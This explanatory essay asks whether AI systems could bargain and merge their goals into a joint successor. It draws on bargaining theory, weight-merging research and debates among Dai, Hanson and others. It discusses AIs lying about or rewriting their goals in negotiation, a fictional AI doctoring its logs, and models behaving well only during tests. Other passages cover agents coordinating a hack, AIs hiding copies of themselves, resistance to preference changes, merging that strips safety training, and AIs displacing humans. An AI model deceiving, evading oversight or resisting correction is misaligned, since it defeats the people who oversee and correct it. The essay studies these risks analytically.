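Critch and Russell say that their result could lead to more successful negotiations if the parties still uphold the contract after its bets are settled. People who have lost a bet often try to back out. An AI that has handed all its assets to a successor can't back out. This makes the bargain more stable, but it also makes a mistake harder to correct.

The theorem also assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and has already learned what it can from them. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should want to hear about it before she bets against him. Critch suggests that she might accept a lower weight in exchange for the information.

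Dai doubts that the theorem applies to every kind of agent. He expects AIs that can merge to use decision-making methods that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents that use such a method combine into one that also uses it. He suspects that updateless decision theory, which he proposed, might already be such a method, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. An agent that follows this theory decides from its original point of view what to do after each possible observation, and then sticks to that plan.

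A step in Critch and Russell's proof suggests that he may be right. They show that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a fixed weighted sum of the utilities each party expected at the start. With equal weights, betting on the cake's colour scores 27 and halving the cake scores 20. An agent that chose its whole plan in advance could therefore keep the same weights forever. It would still give Alice the red cake, though, so the bets would remain.

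### Who gets how much weight?

Critch points out that his theorem doesn't determine each party's starting weight. A policy that serves only one party is also Pareto-optimal, but nobody would expect two nations to agree on it. The starting weights have to come from bargaining, whose outcome depends on what each party would get if the talks failed.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems. His solution is the deal that gives the largest product of the two parties' gains, where each party's gain is measured against what it would get without a deal.

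Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI could share 100 tonnes of metal. A war would destroy 30 tonnes and leave the rest to the winner. The paperclip AI would win five times out of seven, so war is worth an average of 50 tonnes to it and 20 to the thumbtack AI. Any peaceful split that gives the paperclip AI between 50 and 80 tonnes is better for both than war. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of their gains over war, which is 65 tonnes for paperclips and 35 for thumbtacks. The product is 15 × 15 = 225, compared with 20 × 10 = 200 for a split of 70 and 30.

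The values handshake in Scott Alexander's story instead divides everything in proportion to each side's chance of victory, which would give the paperclip AI about 71 tonnes and the thumbtack AI 29. Both would still be better off than if they fought, so they could agree that the split should depend on power and still disagree about who gets 6 tonnes.

Nash's method doesn't require the parties to agree on units. If the paperclip AI gave itself ten points per tonne instead of one, every product would be ten times as large, and the best split would still be 65 and 35. Dai has suggested that AIs with direct access to their own utility functions could use formal methods like this one more easily.

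Some bargains over weights also matter less than they seem to. In the first section's example of two plots, every weight on trees between 0.25 and 0.75 gives 30 trees and 30 wells, which is also Nash's solution if each parent would get 10 on its own. But no fixed weights would reliably produce a 65–35 split of the metal, just as none would reliably produce the 60–40 mix in the values handshake, so the parents would have to write the split into the successor's goal.

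### Lying about goals, and changing them

Nash's solution assumes that both sides know what each would get from a war. If the paperclip AI doesn't know how strong the thumbtack AI is, the thumbtack AI can claim that war would get it 40 tonnes instead of 20. The solution then gives 55 tonnes to paperclips and 45 to thumbtacks, which is 10 more for thumbtacks than if their AI had told the truth. But if the paperclip AI also exaggerates and claims 65, the claims add up to 105 tonnes, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. If neither backs down, they fight and destroy 30 tonnes.

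Critch lists this temptation among the unsolved problems of his approach. He says the parties might also misreport their beliefs to make the machine's decisions seem more important to them than they are.

Better negotiating procedures can reduce the problem but not remove it. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. They proved that if it is uncertain which of them values the item more, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values it more. For example, if each one's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, even the best procedure produces a sale only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. The theorem is about selling a single item, but two AIs that each hide how well they would do alone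 have much the same problem, and may miss some mergers that would benefit both.

AIs that could read each other's goals and plans could hide less from each other, and the theorem doesn't apply when both sides know each other's valuations. But inspection can't stop an AI from actually changing its goals before the talks begin. The thumbtack AI could rewrite its utility function so that war was worth an extra 20 tonnes to it, whatever the result. Its claim that war is worth 40 tonnes would then be true, and an inspection would confirm it. It would get 45 tonnes instead of 35, and since no war would take place, the change wouldn't set back its original goal.

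This trick is more dangerous than lying, because an AI that is only bluffing can still back down. If both AIs changed their goals in this way, they might really prefer war to every possible split. They could try to prevent this by agreeing to merge the goals they had before they knew about each other, but each would need a trustworthy record of what the other used to want.

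## What happens when today's AI models are merged?

Engineers already merge AI models by combining the numbers inside them. These mergers are the most direct evidence available about merging AI systems, although the models never bargain with each other and may have no goals to combine.

Most of the work is on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers also call these numbers weights, hence the name "weight merging", but they are unrelated to the weights that two AIs might bargain over.

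Developers pretrain a network on a huge amount of text, which gives it general abilities. They can then fine-tune copies of it, training each a little further for a particular job. Weight merging usually combines fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained network.

### Averaging and adding

The simplest method averages each parameter across the copies. *Model soups* (2022) found that the averaged model is often better than the best single copy and needs no more computing power to run.

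*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) uses a slightly different calculation for copies fine-tuned for different jobs. Subtracting the parent's parameters from a copy's gives a list of the changes that fine-tuning made, called a task vector. Adding one task vector to the parent recreates the fine-tuned copy. Adding two task vectors to the parent gives a model that can do both jobs, sometimes better than the separate copies. Engineers can also scale a task vector up or down, or subtract it.

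Here is how the methods would treat three parameters:

| | Parent | Change in copy A | Change in copy B | Average of the copies | Parent plus both changes | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter 1 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Parameter 2 | 2.0 | +0.8 | −0.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Parameter 3 | 0.5 | +0.02 | −0.4 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

Fine-tuning raised parameter 2 in one copy and lowered it in the other. Averaging or adding the two changes mostly cancels them out, so the merged model may do both jobs worse. Researchers call this interference. Fine-tuning also produces many tiny changes that may be noise, such as copy A's change to parameter 3.

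*TIES-Merging* (2023) tries to solve both problems in three steps, described in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024). It sets the smallest changes to zero, finds which direction has the larger total change for each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. Copy B's change to parameter 2 therefore disappears. The method improved merged models in a range of tests, but it is a crude way to settle a conflict because the larger change isn't necessarily more important.

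### Why the copies need the same parent

Two separately trained networks can behave identically, yet averaging them can produce a useless network. Suppose two tiny networks score how likely a picture is to show a cat. Each has two hidden units, which do the intermediate steps of the calculation. One unit responds to fur and raises the score by 1, and the other responds to wheels and lowers it by 1. But the fur unit comes first in one network and second in the other.

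Averaging them gives two units that each respond partly to fur and partly to wheels. Each unit's effect on the score is the average of +1 and −1, which is zero. The merged network therefore gives every picture the same score.

The order of a network's units is arbitrary, so a network with just two layers of ten units has about 13 trillion equivalent versions. Weber and Camerer's laboratory companies had a similar problem, because the two pairs of students had different names for the same picture. But the students could learn each other's names for the pictures over a few rounds, while averaging happens in one step, which leaves no time for learning.

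Copies of one parent avoid this problem because they inherit the same order of units. They also tend to stay close to each other. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, consider a shared pretrained parent the most important factor in whether language models merge well. They give a limit on how much averaging can hurt two trained copies:

loss of the merged model − average loss of the copies ≤ (c ÷ 8) × (distance between the copies)²

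Loss measures error, and c is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve as the parameters change. Doubling the distance between the copies quadruples the maximum damage.

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one image classifier to match those of another, independently trained one. They could then blend the two in any proportion without raising the loss. But they also found a counterexample to the theory that reordering is generally enough to make this possible.

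Language models from different developers are harder to merge, because they often have different structures and their parameters don't correspond. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) notes that existing methods overwhelmingly assume the same starting point and structure. *Transport and Merge* (2026) avoids this requirement by finding parts of two models that respond similarly to the same inputs, then combining their parameters. It reports consistent gains, but the method is designed to improve one model with knowledge from another, which is closer to a takeover than a compromise. *NinaXander* (2026) leaves both models' parameters unchanged and converts signals between parts of the two models.

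With current methods, two AIs built separately, like the American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027*, could not create a joint successor like that scenario's Consensus-1 by averaging their weights. They would probably have to train a new system.

### Averaging two rewards

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the weight-merging method that comes closest to a compromise between goals. The method uses reward models, separate networks trained on human judgements to score a language model's answers. Developers fine-tune the language model to get higher scores.

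In one experiment, Rame and colleagues wanted summaries of news articles that were both complete and factually accurate. They started with LLaMA-7b, a language model from Meta with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy on a reward for completeness and another on a reward for accuracy, then mixed the two:

merged parameters = (1 − λ) × completeness copy + λ × accuracy copy

Setting λ to 0 gives the completeness copy, setting it to 1 gives the accuracy copy, and values in between give a range of trade-offs.

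The more obvious method is to combine the rewards before training, in a weighted sum like the one in Harsanyi's theorem, and fine-tune a single copy on the total. But this requires a new round of training for every set of reward weights. Comparing eleven mixes, with one reward's weight going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, would take eleven rounds instead of two.

In the real experiments, the merged models generally scored higher than a random choice between the original copies would, although averaging parameters could easily have produced a model that was bad at both tasks. Suppose the completeness copy scores 10 for completeness and 4 for accuracy, and the accuracy copy scores the reverse. Choosing a copy at random for each article would average 7 on both, and this is the kind of score the merged models generally beat. Similarly, in the example of the two plots of land, a merged AI did better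 for both parents than a coin toss.

Rame and colleagues also compared the full range of trade-offs each method produced. They measured the area between the results and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better, but the numbers can't be compared across tasks.

| Task | Averaging the copies | Training on weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
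| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Averaging was about 8% worse on news, about 1% better on Reddit and equally good on captions, which is impressive for a method that needs much less training.

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of an image generator on different measures of how attractive a picture is. When they merged the copies, giving the second a 10% or 20% share, the merged model's pictures scored higher than the first copy's on both measures, including the one the first copy was trained on.

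These goals were not far apart, though. A good summary is both complete and accurate, and people who disagree about attractive pictures still agree about many of them. The goals conflicted more in a test where a model had to find objects in images, because training it on small objects made it worse at large ones. An equal average of copies trained on small, medium and large objects performed only as well as the model they started from. Training on all three rewards together did no better, so averaging probably didn't cause the lack of improvement.

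The merged model also has no explicit compromise goal, though it behaves much like a model trained on a weighted sum, at least on the kinds of task that Rame and colleagues tested. Their mathematical guarantees cover only a simplified case in which the copies stay close together. A successor that controlled everything its parents owned would face many situations unlike those in any test, and averaging that worked well on news articles might not preserve the compromise in those situations.

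### Better scores and broken text

Weight merging has since become a mainstream part of language model development, according to Song and Zheng, and merged models have reached the top of public rankings. But more recent studies have found problems that don't always show up in average scores.

Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, used merging to balance different human preferences. They tested three popular methods, including TIES-Merging, on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Merging could make parts of a model's text degenerate even when its overall performance seemed to improve. Rame and colleagues' comparison relied on scores from reward models, which could miss this kind of damage if most of the text was good.

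Merged models may also do several jobs adequately but none as well as the specialized models they were made from. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) fine-tuned separate models for different language pairs and merged them. The merged models translated more languages than the original model did, especially when the specialized models had all learned to translate into the same language. But the merged models didn't match the specialized models' best performance.

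The translation study traced the problem to how the specialists represented the languages they were translating into. The specialists mostly used the same parts of the network, but in incompatible ways. Two copies of the same parent model therefore won't necessarily stay compatible.

The amount of fine-tuning matters too. *Are We Merging the Right Models?* fine-tuned small models for five purposes, including mathematics, coding and safety, for 25% to 500% of the ideal training time. Simple averaging became much worse when the copies had trained for too long, while methods that discard many of the changes from fine-tuning worked best when the copies had trained well beyond the ideal time. So training each copy to perform as well as possible on its own may not produce the best merged model.

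### Losing safety training

Developers fine-tune language models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive language. If only one of the merged copies has this training, the merged model may lose some of its effect. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud and colleagues (2024) found that popular merging methods can pass on a badly aligned model's faults along with its skills. *Transport and Merge* warns that unsafe behaviour could also pass between models with different structures.

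*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) shows the loss in a simple case. It merged two models trained to follow instructions, each with its pretrained parent, which lacked that training. On a test of toxic language, the merged models became less safe as the parent's share increased, until they were about as safe as the parents, which scored around 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. For one model, they stayed between 60% and 62%.

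According to the study, such a merger creates no new risk, because the pretrained parent is already public and the merged model must be at least as safe as that parent. The flat knowledge scores partly support this. But a merged model that follows instructions well and has lost some of its refusals could be more useful to a criminal than a parent that follows instructions badly, even if both contain the same knowledge.

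The damage can also be hard to see. *AlignMerge* (2025) found that simple merging caused a small but important set of failures on harmful or ambiguous requests. Some answers had drifted from those of the copy with the best safety training but weren't bad enough for a filter to block. The paper proposes a method that limits this drift without reproducing that copy's worst faults, such as refusing to discuss protests at all.

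Merging can also protect safety training. Fine-tuning a safe model for a new task often makes it less safe. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that averaging the versions from before and after fine-tuning reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task. So whether merging harms safety depends on which models are merged and in what proportions.

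A future AI that cared about humans might lose much of that concern in a merger if its partner didn't share it, even if nobody intended the loss. But if the AI understood this risk, it could test whether its successor still cared about humans before handing anything over. Developers who merge models only for better scores may not run such tests.

### Do language models have goals to merge?

Safety training changes how a model behaves, but a model can behave in a certain way without having a goal. Value merging as Dai first proposed it needs a utility function, or at least preferences consistent enough to write as one. Some writers argue, however, that AIs could merge without an explicit utility function.

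Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model many pairs of these descriptions and asked which state it would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B".

The models didn't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function with some randomness in it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The chance that the model chooses x over y is:

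P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ uses the standard bell curve to turn the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), so the model should choose x about 73% of the time. If one such function predicts a model's choices well, the model's preferences are roughly consistent.

The fit improved as the models got larger. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, which is how Harsanyi's theorem assumes agents value gambles.

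More capable models also had more similar utilities, probably because their developers pretrained them on much of the same data. If this trend continued, two AIs would have less to compromise about, and conflicts like the one between the paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker might be rare. But AIs that agreed with each other wouldn't necessarily agree with humans. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones.

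A common objection is that a language model's preferences shift with the wording of the question, so a single utility function may describe the questionnaire better than the model. To account for framing, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the two outcomes in both orders and combined the answers. If a model answered "A" both times, it had chosen each outcome once, and they counted it as indifferent. This corrects for a tendency to choose the first option, but not for every other effect of wording.

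Their own results suggest that the form of the question matters. A model that seemed to value some nationalities' lives more than others might deny it if asked outright. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. This is much better than chance if there are many options, but nearly 40% of the answers did not match.

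Consistency also isn't enough to show that a model has goals. A program that ranked outcomes by how cheerful their descriptions sounded would never produce a cycle, but it would do nothing to bring those outcomes about. The open questions are better evidence because the models had to come up with their own answers, but they still only had to name an option. On present evidence, large language models have fairly consistent stated preferences, but it is much less clear how much those preferences guide their actions.

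### Working together and choosing the mix

AI systems can also cooperate without merging. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, over several days, OpenAI agents used a shared message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Developers can also run two models side by side and combine their answers, which researchers call an ensemble. Rame and colleagues found that an ensemble of their caption models did better than averaging the models' parameters, but it needed twice as much computation to run. The two models stay intact, so an ensemble is closer to a joint organisation than to a successor.

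In weight merging, people make all the decisions that two AIs would have to bargain over. Rame and colleagues chose the rewards, trained the copies and could pick λ after seeing how each mix performed. If they disliked the result, they could choose another λ because they still had the original copies, whereas two AIs that handed everything to a successor could not go back and try again.

Nobody asks the models for their consent, and some might not give it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed, and found that larger models were less inclined to accept reversals of their strongest preferences. They don't claim that current models actively resist such changes, and a copy of LLaMA-7b can't refuse a 10% share in a merger. But an AI that held to its goals in this way would have a reason to refuse any merger that gave them too little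 weight.

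## Which causes of merger failure would carry over to AI systems?

Company mergers fail for at least six reasons, and each depends on a condition that merging AIs may not meet. For example, mismatched shorthand causes trouble only when people who learned to work separately have to start working together. A merger that produced a single new AI would not have this problem, because that AI would have no colleagues to misunderstand.

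Which causes would carry over therefore depends largely on the form of the merger. A new system may replace both original systems, the originals may survive and rewrite their goals to match, or they may keep their own goals and form a joint organisation.

| Cause of failure | Condition it depends on | Successor | Rewritten goals | Joint organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased deciders | Whoever decides is overconfident or gains personally | Possible, before the merger | Possible, before the merger | Possible, at every new decision |
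| Overpayment | One side misjudges what the other is worth | Possible, and permanent | Possible, and hard to undo | Possible, but open to renegotiation |
| Mismatched codes | Members learned their shorthand separately | Only in the records it inherits | Yes | Yes |
| Differing beliefs | Members still disagree about facts | No, if the design settles them | Yes, unless they rewrite their beliefs too | Yes |
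| Members who keep their own goals | The merger leaves their goals unchanged | No, if the parents' check works | No, if the rewriting is genuine | Yes |
| Integration work | Two sets of skills, records and machines have to fit together | Yes | Some | Yes |

Managers who build empires through mergers do it with shareholders' money. An AI that controls its own resources has no shareholders to exploit, so it won't have this bias unless it is negotiating for someone else, as Agent-5 does for Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Overconfidence is harder to rule out, and the AIs that go ahead with a merger will still tend to be those that underestimated its drawbacks. An AI that knows this can add a safety margin to its estimate, but the first AIs to merge will have no earlier cases to use in deciding how large the margin should be.

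Overpayment usually requires one side to know something the other doesn't and to have a reason to hide it. Wei Dai illustrates this with a monopolist. If it knew the most each customer would pay, it could charge each one slightly less and make every worthwhile sale. But it can't find out by asking, because the customers would all name a low figure. Agents with the same values could ask each other and get an honest answer. Merging AIs couldn't rely on this honesty when negotiating terms, because they have to settle how much weight each one's values get while those values still differ.

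Two AIs that rewrote their goals to match would be in much the same position as the students in Weber and Camerer's experiment, who were paid more if they worked fast together but had learned different names for the same pictures. The AIs might learn each other's shorthand much faster than the students did. A single successor that replaced both AIs would have only its own shorthand, but it would still inherit two archives of notes that it didn't write.

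Dai's procedure combines the parents' prior beliefs as well as their goals, so the successor starts with one view of the world. Parents that rewrote only their goals could end up like Van den Steen's managers and employees, who want the same result but disagree about how to get it. Each AI would use its machines for the plan it believed in and consider the other's work a waste.

In company mergers, members with their own goals cause the lobbying, many of the resignations and much of the trouble over pay. Of the three forms, only the joint organisation is certain to have this problem. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-1 deal with it by mixing their copies together so that neither can defect. This is a form of supervision that they have to maintain for as long as the organisation lasts.

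The same scenario includes an ordinary company merger, between the American AI developers Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph. The shareholders reach a compromise in which NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the enlarged company and its chief executive becomes president. But the company keeps only one flagship AI, Elaris's Elara-3, which replaces NeuroMorph's.

### Checking once instead of for ever

Dai concluded in 2008 that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything. Dai's main argument for merging is that the merging AIs have to check their successor only once, whereas a company has to keep watching its staff.

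The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the parts of an AI need not have different preferences from the whole. Such an AI would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe or hire away, which would also make it better at keeping secrets. A reader quoted this passage under Wei Dai's 2019 post on economies of scale.

Suppose supervising a merged company costs $10 million a year, and inspecting a successor once costs $100 million. The inspection pays for itself after ten years, and the savings continue for as long as the successor exists. But if the successor's goals can change and it needs a new inspection every five years, the inspections cost an average of $20 million a year, twice as much as supervising the company. The parents would also no longer be there to carry out the later inspections.

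Dai's argument therefore holds only if the parents can read a new AI's goals and those goals stay the same. The parents must also be able to build an AI with the goals they agreed on and pass on what they know to it.

### Can the parents read its goals?

Dai's view that a new AI is easier to check than an existing one is plausible. An existing AI can send its partner a copy of its source code, but the partner can't be sure the AI is running that code. If two AIs build a third together, both can watch every step.

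A deliberately designed machine might also be much easier to understand than a person. If someone offered you a perfect average of your values and your enemy's, you probably couldn't tell whether it was accurate. You might well reject a fair offer because you had misjudged what your enemy wanted.

Today's leading AIs are neural networks, and whatever goals they have are encoded somewhere in billions of parameters. Sceptics say that expecting AIs to trust each other after reading each other's code is like expecting people to cooperate after looking at each other's brain scans. If merging AIs trained their successor as a neural network too, they could watch every parameter change and still not know what its goals would be.

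They could also test the new AI, but if it recognised a test, it might behave well only until the test was over. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario, Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months, and the result is still ambiguous. However, Agent-4 had doctored its logs, which a new AI under joint construction couldn't do. The scenario is therefore compatible with Dai's view, though it gives little reason to think that even a very thorough check would be conclusive.

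One parent may also be much better at designing AIs, so it could build in a flaw that the other can't find. The weaker parent would then have good reason to refuse the merger, even if the stronger one were honest.

### Can they build what they agreed on?

A compromise is useless if nobody knows how to build an AI that will pursue it. The parent systems would face the same problem human developers face now, and they would have to get two sets of goals right.

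A commenter on Dai's first 2019 post, about AIs that coordinate by merging, objected that even if an AI behaves as if it were maximising a utility function, that function may be buried in a neural network and hard to write down. Dai replied that the AI would only need to isolate the part of the network that served as its utility function, not write the function down. Two AIs could then build a successor that maximised a weighted average of the outputs of the two parts. But they would probably have to understand what was inside those parts to agree on the weights.

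An AI's goals may be so entangled with the rest of its network that nobody can isolate them. Dai answered that some other AIs would probably have cleanly separable goals and be nearly as intelligent. Those AIs could merge, and would then outcompete the ones that couldn't. This prediction assumes that an AI can have separable goals without losing much ability. So far, developers have had the most success with large networks that nobody designed to have separable goals.

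Dai later replied more generally that AIs could negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values, even if none of them had a utility function. The closest human equivalent he could think of was having and raising children together, though he expected AIs to find their version much easier and more effective. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because children often grow up to want things that neither parent wanted.

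He also thought AIs with simple values would have an advantage. "Make paperclips" is presumably easier to specify exactly than everything that matters to people. If a paperclip maker merged with an AI that cared about human welfare, the successor might inherit the first goal perfectly and only a rough version of the second. This could happen even if the two had agreed on fair weights, so overpayment wouldn't be the cause.

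### Will its goals stay the same?

The most detailed discussion of changing goals concerns emulations, hypothetical computer copies of human brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman describes groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Their makers could thoroughly test a saved emulation for loyalty, then run many copies. This resembles Dai's single check, since every copy starts with the loyalties of the emulation that was tested.

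But copies with different experiences might develop different values. Shulman suggests that each copy could agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time. A fresh copy of the same saved state would then replace it, so no copy would run long enough for its values to drift.

The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Shulman On Superorgs*, points out that deleting copies would greatly reduce innovation, because what each copy has learned would be lost. If the group keeps its experienced copies instead, it may have no easy way to combine them into one mind with all their skills. It could pick the copy that was best on average, but that copy might be worse at every job than the specialist for that job.

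Wei Dai thinks differing values are less of a problem for AIs that developers build from scratch than for emulations. The best emulations for different jobs may come from people with different values, whereas copies of one AI could probably specialise and stay loyal. He may be right, but a successor formed by a merger that ran mines on one continent and laboratories on another would still have to keep checking that its copies had the same goals, which is an agency cost. This might take much less work than supervising people, since the successor could compare each copy with the saved original.

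### Can they pass on their skills?

Machines and files are easy to hand over to a successor, but skills may not be. An acquired company's skills are partly in the heads of its employees, who often leave. A neural network can't lose skills this way because they are in its parameters, but these are hard to combine with another network's unless both were trained from the same base model.

The successor could learn by studying the work of both parents, although it might need a lot of training and lose some of their abilities. It could also keep copies of the old AIs as specialist tools. But those copies would have their own goals, so the successor would have to supervise them, which the merger was meant to avoid.

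Some writers argued in 2025 that AIs would share skills so easily that they would have no reason to stay separate. On their view, people need contracts because they can't verify each other's commitments, and prices because they can't see each other's preferences. An AI that mastered contract law could copy the relevant parameters to other AIs, which would instantly gain years of experience. Asking how such AIs would trade would be like asking how the left half of a brain trades with the right. If they are right, most causes of merger failure would also disappear, because there would never be two organisations to combine.

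Critics found several problems with the idea of AI systems copying skills from one another. Copies of a language model can send each other text, but each can take in only a limited amount at once. A model could instead keep learning on the job, but this remains an unsolved problem, and new lessons may overwrite old skills. Another critic compared the idea to copying code from someone else's software library, which is easy, but fitting the code into your own program takes a lot of work, and the supplier may have tampered with it. An AI would likewise need to check that a skill from another AI served its own interests.

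One defender replied that AIs could usually get by with a summary of what another had learned. People become competent at most jobs within about three years, and some of what they learn is general professional knowledge that an AI would already have. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about limited space, and copies of a single AI might well share skills this way. But two AIs with different goals would each still have to decide whether the other's summary was honest.

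### Can AIs with the same values still coordinate badly?

Hanson's remark that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination" comes from the same reply to Shulman. Shulman's argument, as Hanson presents it, is that a mind's values could fit in a fairly small file, so every part of a large system could use the same file with hardly any extra resources. The gains could be enormous, especially in war. For example, a superorganism whose members didn't mind dying might launch a first strike that destroyed its enemy even if the retaliation would kill 90% of its own population, which a country of self-interested people wouldn't do.

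Hanson doubts that values are so easy to separate from the rest of a mind. He also observes that evolution and human organisations have produced much more sharing of values on small scales than on large ones. Values are more uniform within a brain than within a family, and within a company than within a country. If sharing values were easy and very useful, he would presumably expect more of it on large scales. He thinks the argument shows, at most, that groups with shared values should be somewhat larger than they are now.

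This history is relevant to the joint organisation, where the members keep their own values. It is weaker evidence about successors, because neither evolution nor any company has managed to copy one set of values exactly into every member. The remark about perfect matching is only a claim that other things matter too. Dai was puzzled that anyone would doubt that most coordination costs come from differences in values.

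Another participant in the 2019 discussion suggested that, to cooperate, people who share values also need to know that they share them, know that the others are willing to cooperate, and understand what they would gain. AIs that can inspect each other might manage this more easily than people do. Cooperation can also fail because people use different shorthand or because a plan is too complicated to explain without much effort.

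Dai also argued more generally that AI designers can explore far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and that some of those minds must be much better at coordinating than people are. He expected designers to look for them because coordination is a competitive advantage. The same participant objected that cooperation isn't always an advantage, because a selfish individual can enjoy what the others provide without contributing. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual. That answers the objection but makes his argument depend on enforcement.

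### Is it harder to agree or to enforce the agreement?

A merger removes the need to enforce promises between the parties, but they still have to bargain over its terms first. If bargaining is what usually stops people from cooperating, being able to merge would help AIs less than Dai expects.

One commenter in 2019 thought that bargaining was the big obstacle for people, as when children fight over a toy or couples argue about who should do the dishes, and that it would be for AIs too. Dai thought that enforcement was usually the larger problem. Everyone in a big company might be better off if they all agreed to stop shirking, infighting and avoiding blame, but nobody could enforce the agreement. Universities reward academics for publishing papers partly because papers are easy to count, and a promise to reward work on the most important problems would be much harder to enforce.

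The example of war could support either side. The commenter suggested that war happens only when two countries don't both know who would win, since otherwise they could agree on the likely result and avoid the damage of fighting. If so, AIs that were better at establishing such facts would have fewer wars. Dai pointed out that the agreement would also have to be enforced, because a country that does badly out of it may fight anyway.

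Company mergers can fail during bargaining or after the deal is done. Omnicom and Publicis never completed their merger, partly because they couldn't agree on who should get the top jobs. USAir completed its merger with Piedmont, but its shareholders suffered because it couldn't keep Piedmont's cheaper labour contracts once the unions objected. Once AIs had merged into a single successor, they would have nothing left to bargain about. A merger of AIs could therefore avoid USAir's problem, but it might still collapse during bargaining, as Omnicom and Publicis's did.

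### Would the ability to merge arrive suddenly?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but he thinks this ability will grow gradually. If so, power would become concentrated in fewer AIs over time, and people could see the harm and respond before it became extreme. He also expects people to hand control of the world to AIs when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. People would then never face a perfectly united coalition of AIs while still in charge.

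An objector replied that gradual growth wouldn't stop sufficiently advanced AIs from eventually acting as a single agent. That is true, but Barnett's claim is mainly about timing. A more serious problem is that AIs might not need to be very united to displace people. The Spanish conquistadors took over much of the Americas while fighting each other.

Barnett's view also fits a joint organisation better than a jointly built successor. A joint organisation can start with a small shared project and grow for years in full view. A successor could appear quite suddenly, because the AIs would have none until they could build one and check that it was trustworthy. The handover to it might be slow enough for people to notice, but only if the AIs couldn't hide it.

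### Handing over without a referee

When one company buys another, it can sue if the seller breaks the contract. Two AIs that together control most of the world's resources would have no court to enforce a deal between them. Dai saw this problem for the last two blocs of AIs that rewrite their own goals. LessWrong's page *value handshakes* quotes Scott Alexander suggesting that superintelligences "that trusted each other" could merge their values, but the quotation doesn't explain how they would come to trust each other.

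A gradual handover, like the one under the treaty in *AI 2027*, reduces the need for trust. The parents agree on a design, build the successor in a place both can watch, and transfer their resources in stages. If each parent starts with 100 machines and transfers ten per round, then after five rounds each has 50 left and the successor has 100. Assuming the successor sides with the parent that keeps the deal, a parent that breaks it at this point has 50 machines against 150. A parent that cheats in the first round, after the other has sent its ten machines, has 100 against the other's 90 and the successor's ten, so it gains nothing over starting a war before the handover.

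This works only if both sides can count the machines. A company that sells its factories can't keep secret copies of them, and people have bodies, which makes it hard for them to escape punishment for breaking an agreement. But an AI is software and might hide a copy of itself almost anywhere. Even with only a few machines, the hidden copy could wait for an opportunity to rebuild.

One participant in an online discussion of this scheme said that almost every business deal he had seen involved some cheating, of a new kind each time. He thought one weak point was the last stage, when both parent AIs are supposed to shut down simultaneously, but he expected the worst one to be something he couldn't imagine. His opponent replied that an AI could devise a much more secure procedure than people can. But the two AIs would also be much better at finding ways around it, so greater intelligence doesn't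 clearly make the handover safer.

Secrets cause trouble before the handover begins. An AI with a hidden weapon will want better terms, but it may lose its advantage if it reveals the weapon to justify them. The other AI could promise it a larger share if the weapon turns out to be real, and the two could agree on how to check. But to make that promise believable, the other AI might have to reveal its own plans. The safest arrangement would be a neutral judge that learned everything about both AIs and controlled enough resources to prevent cheating. Such a judge would be almost as hard to build as the successor, and the AIs would need it before they had agreed on terms.

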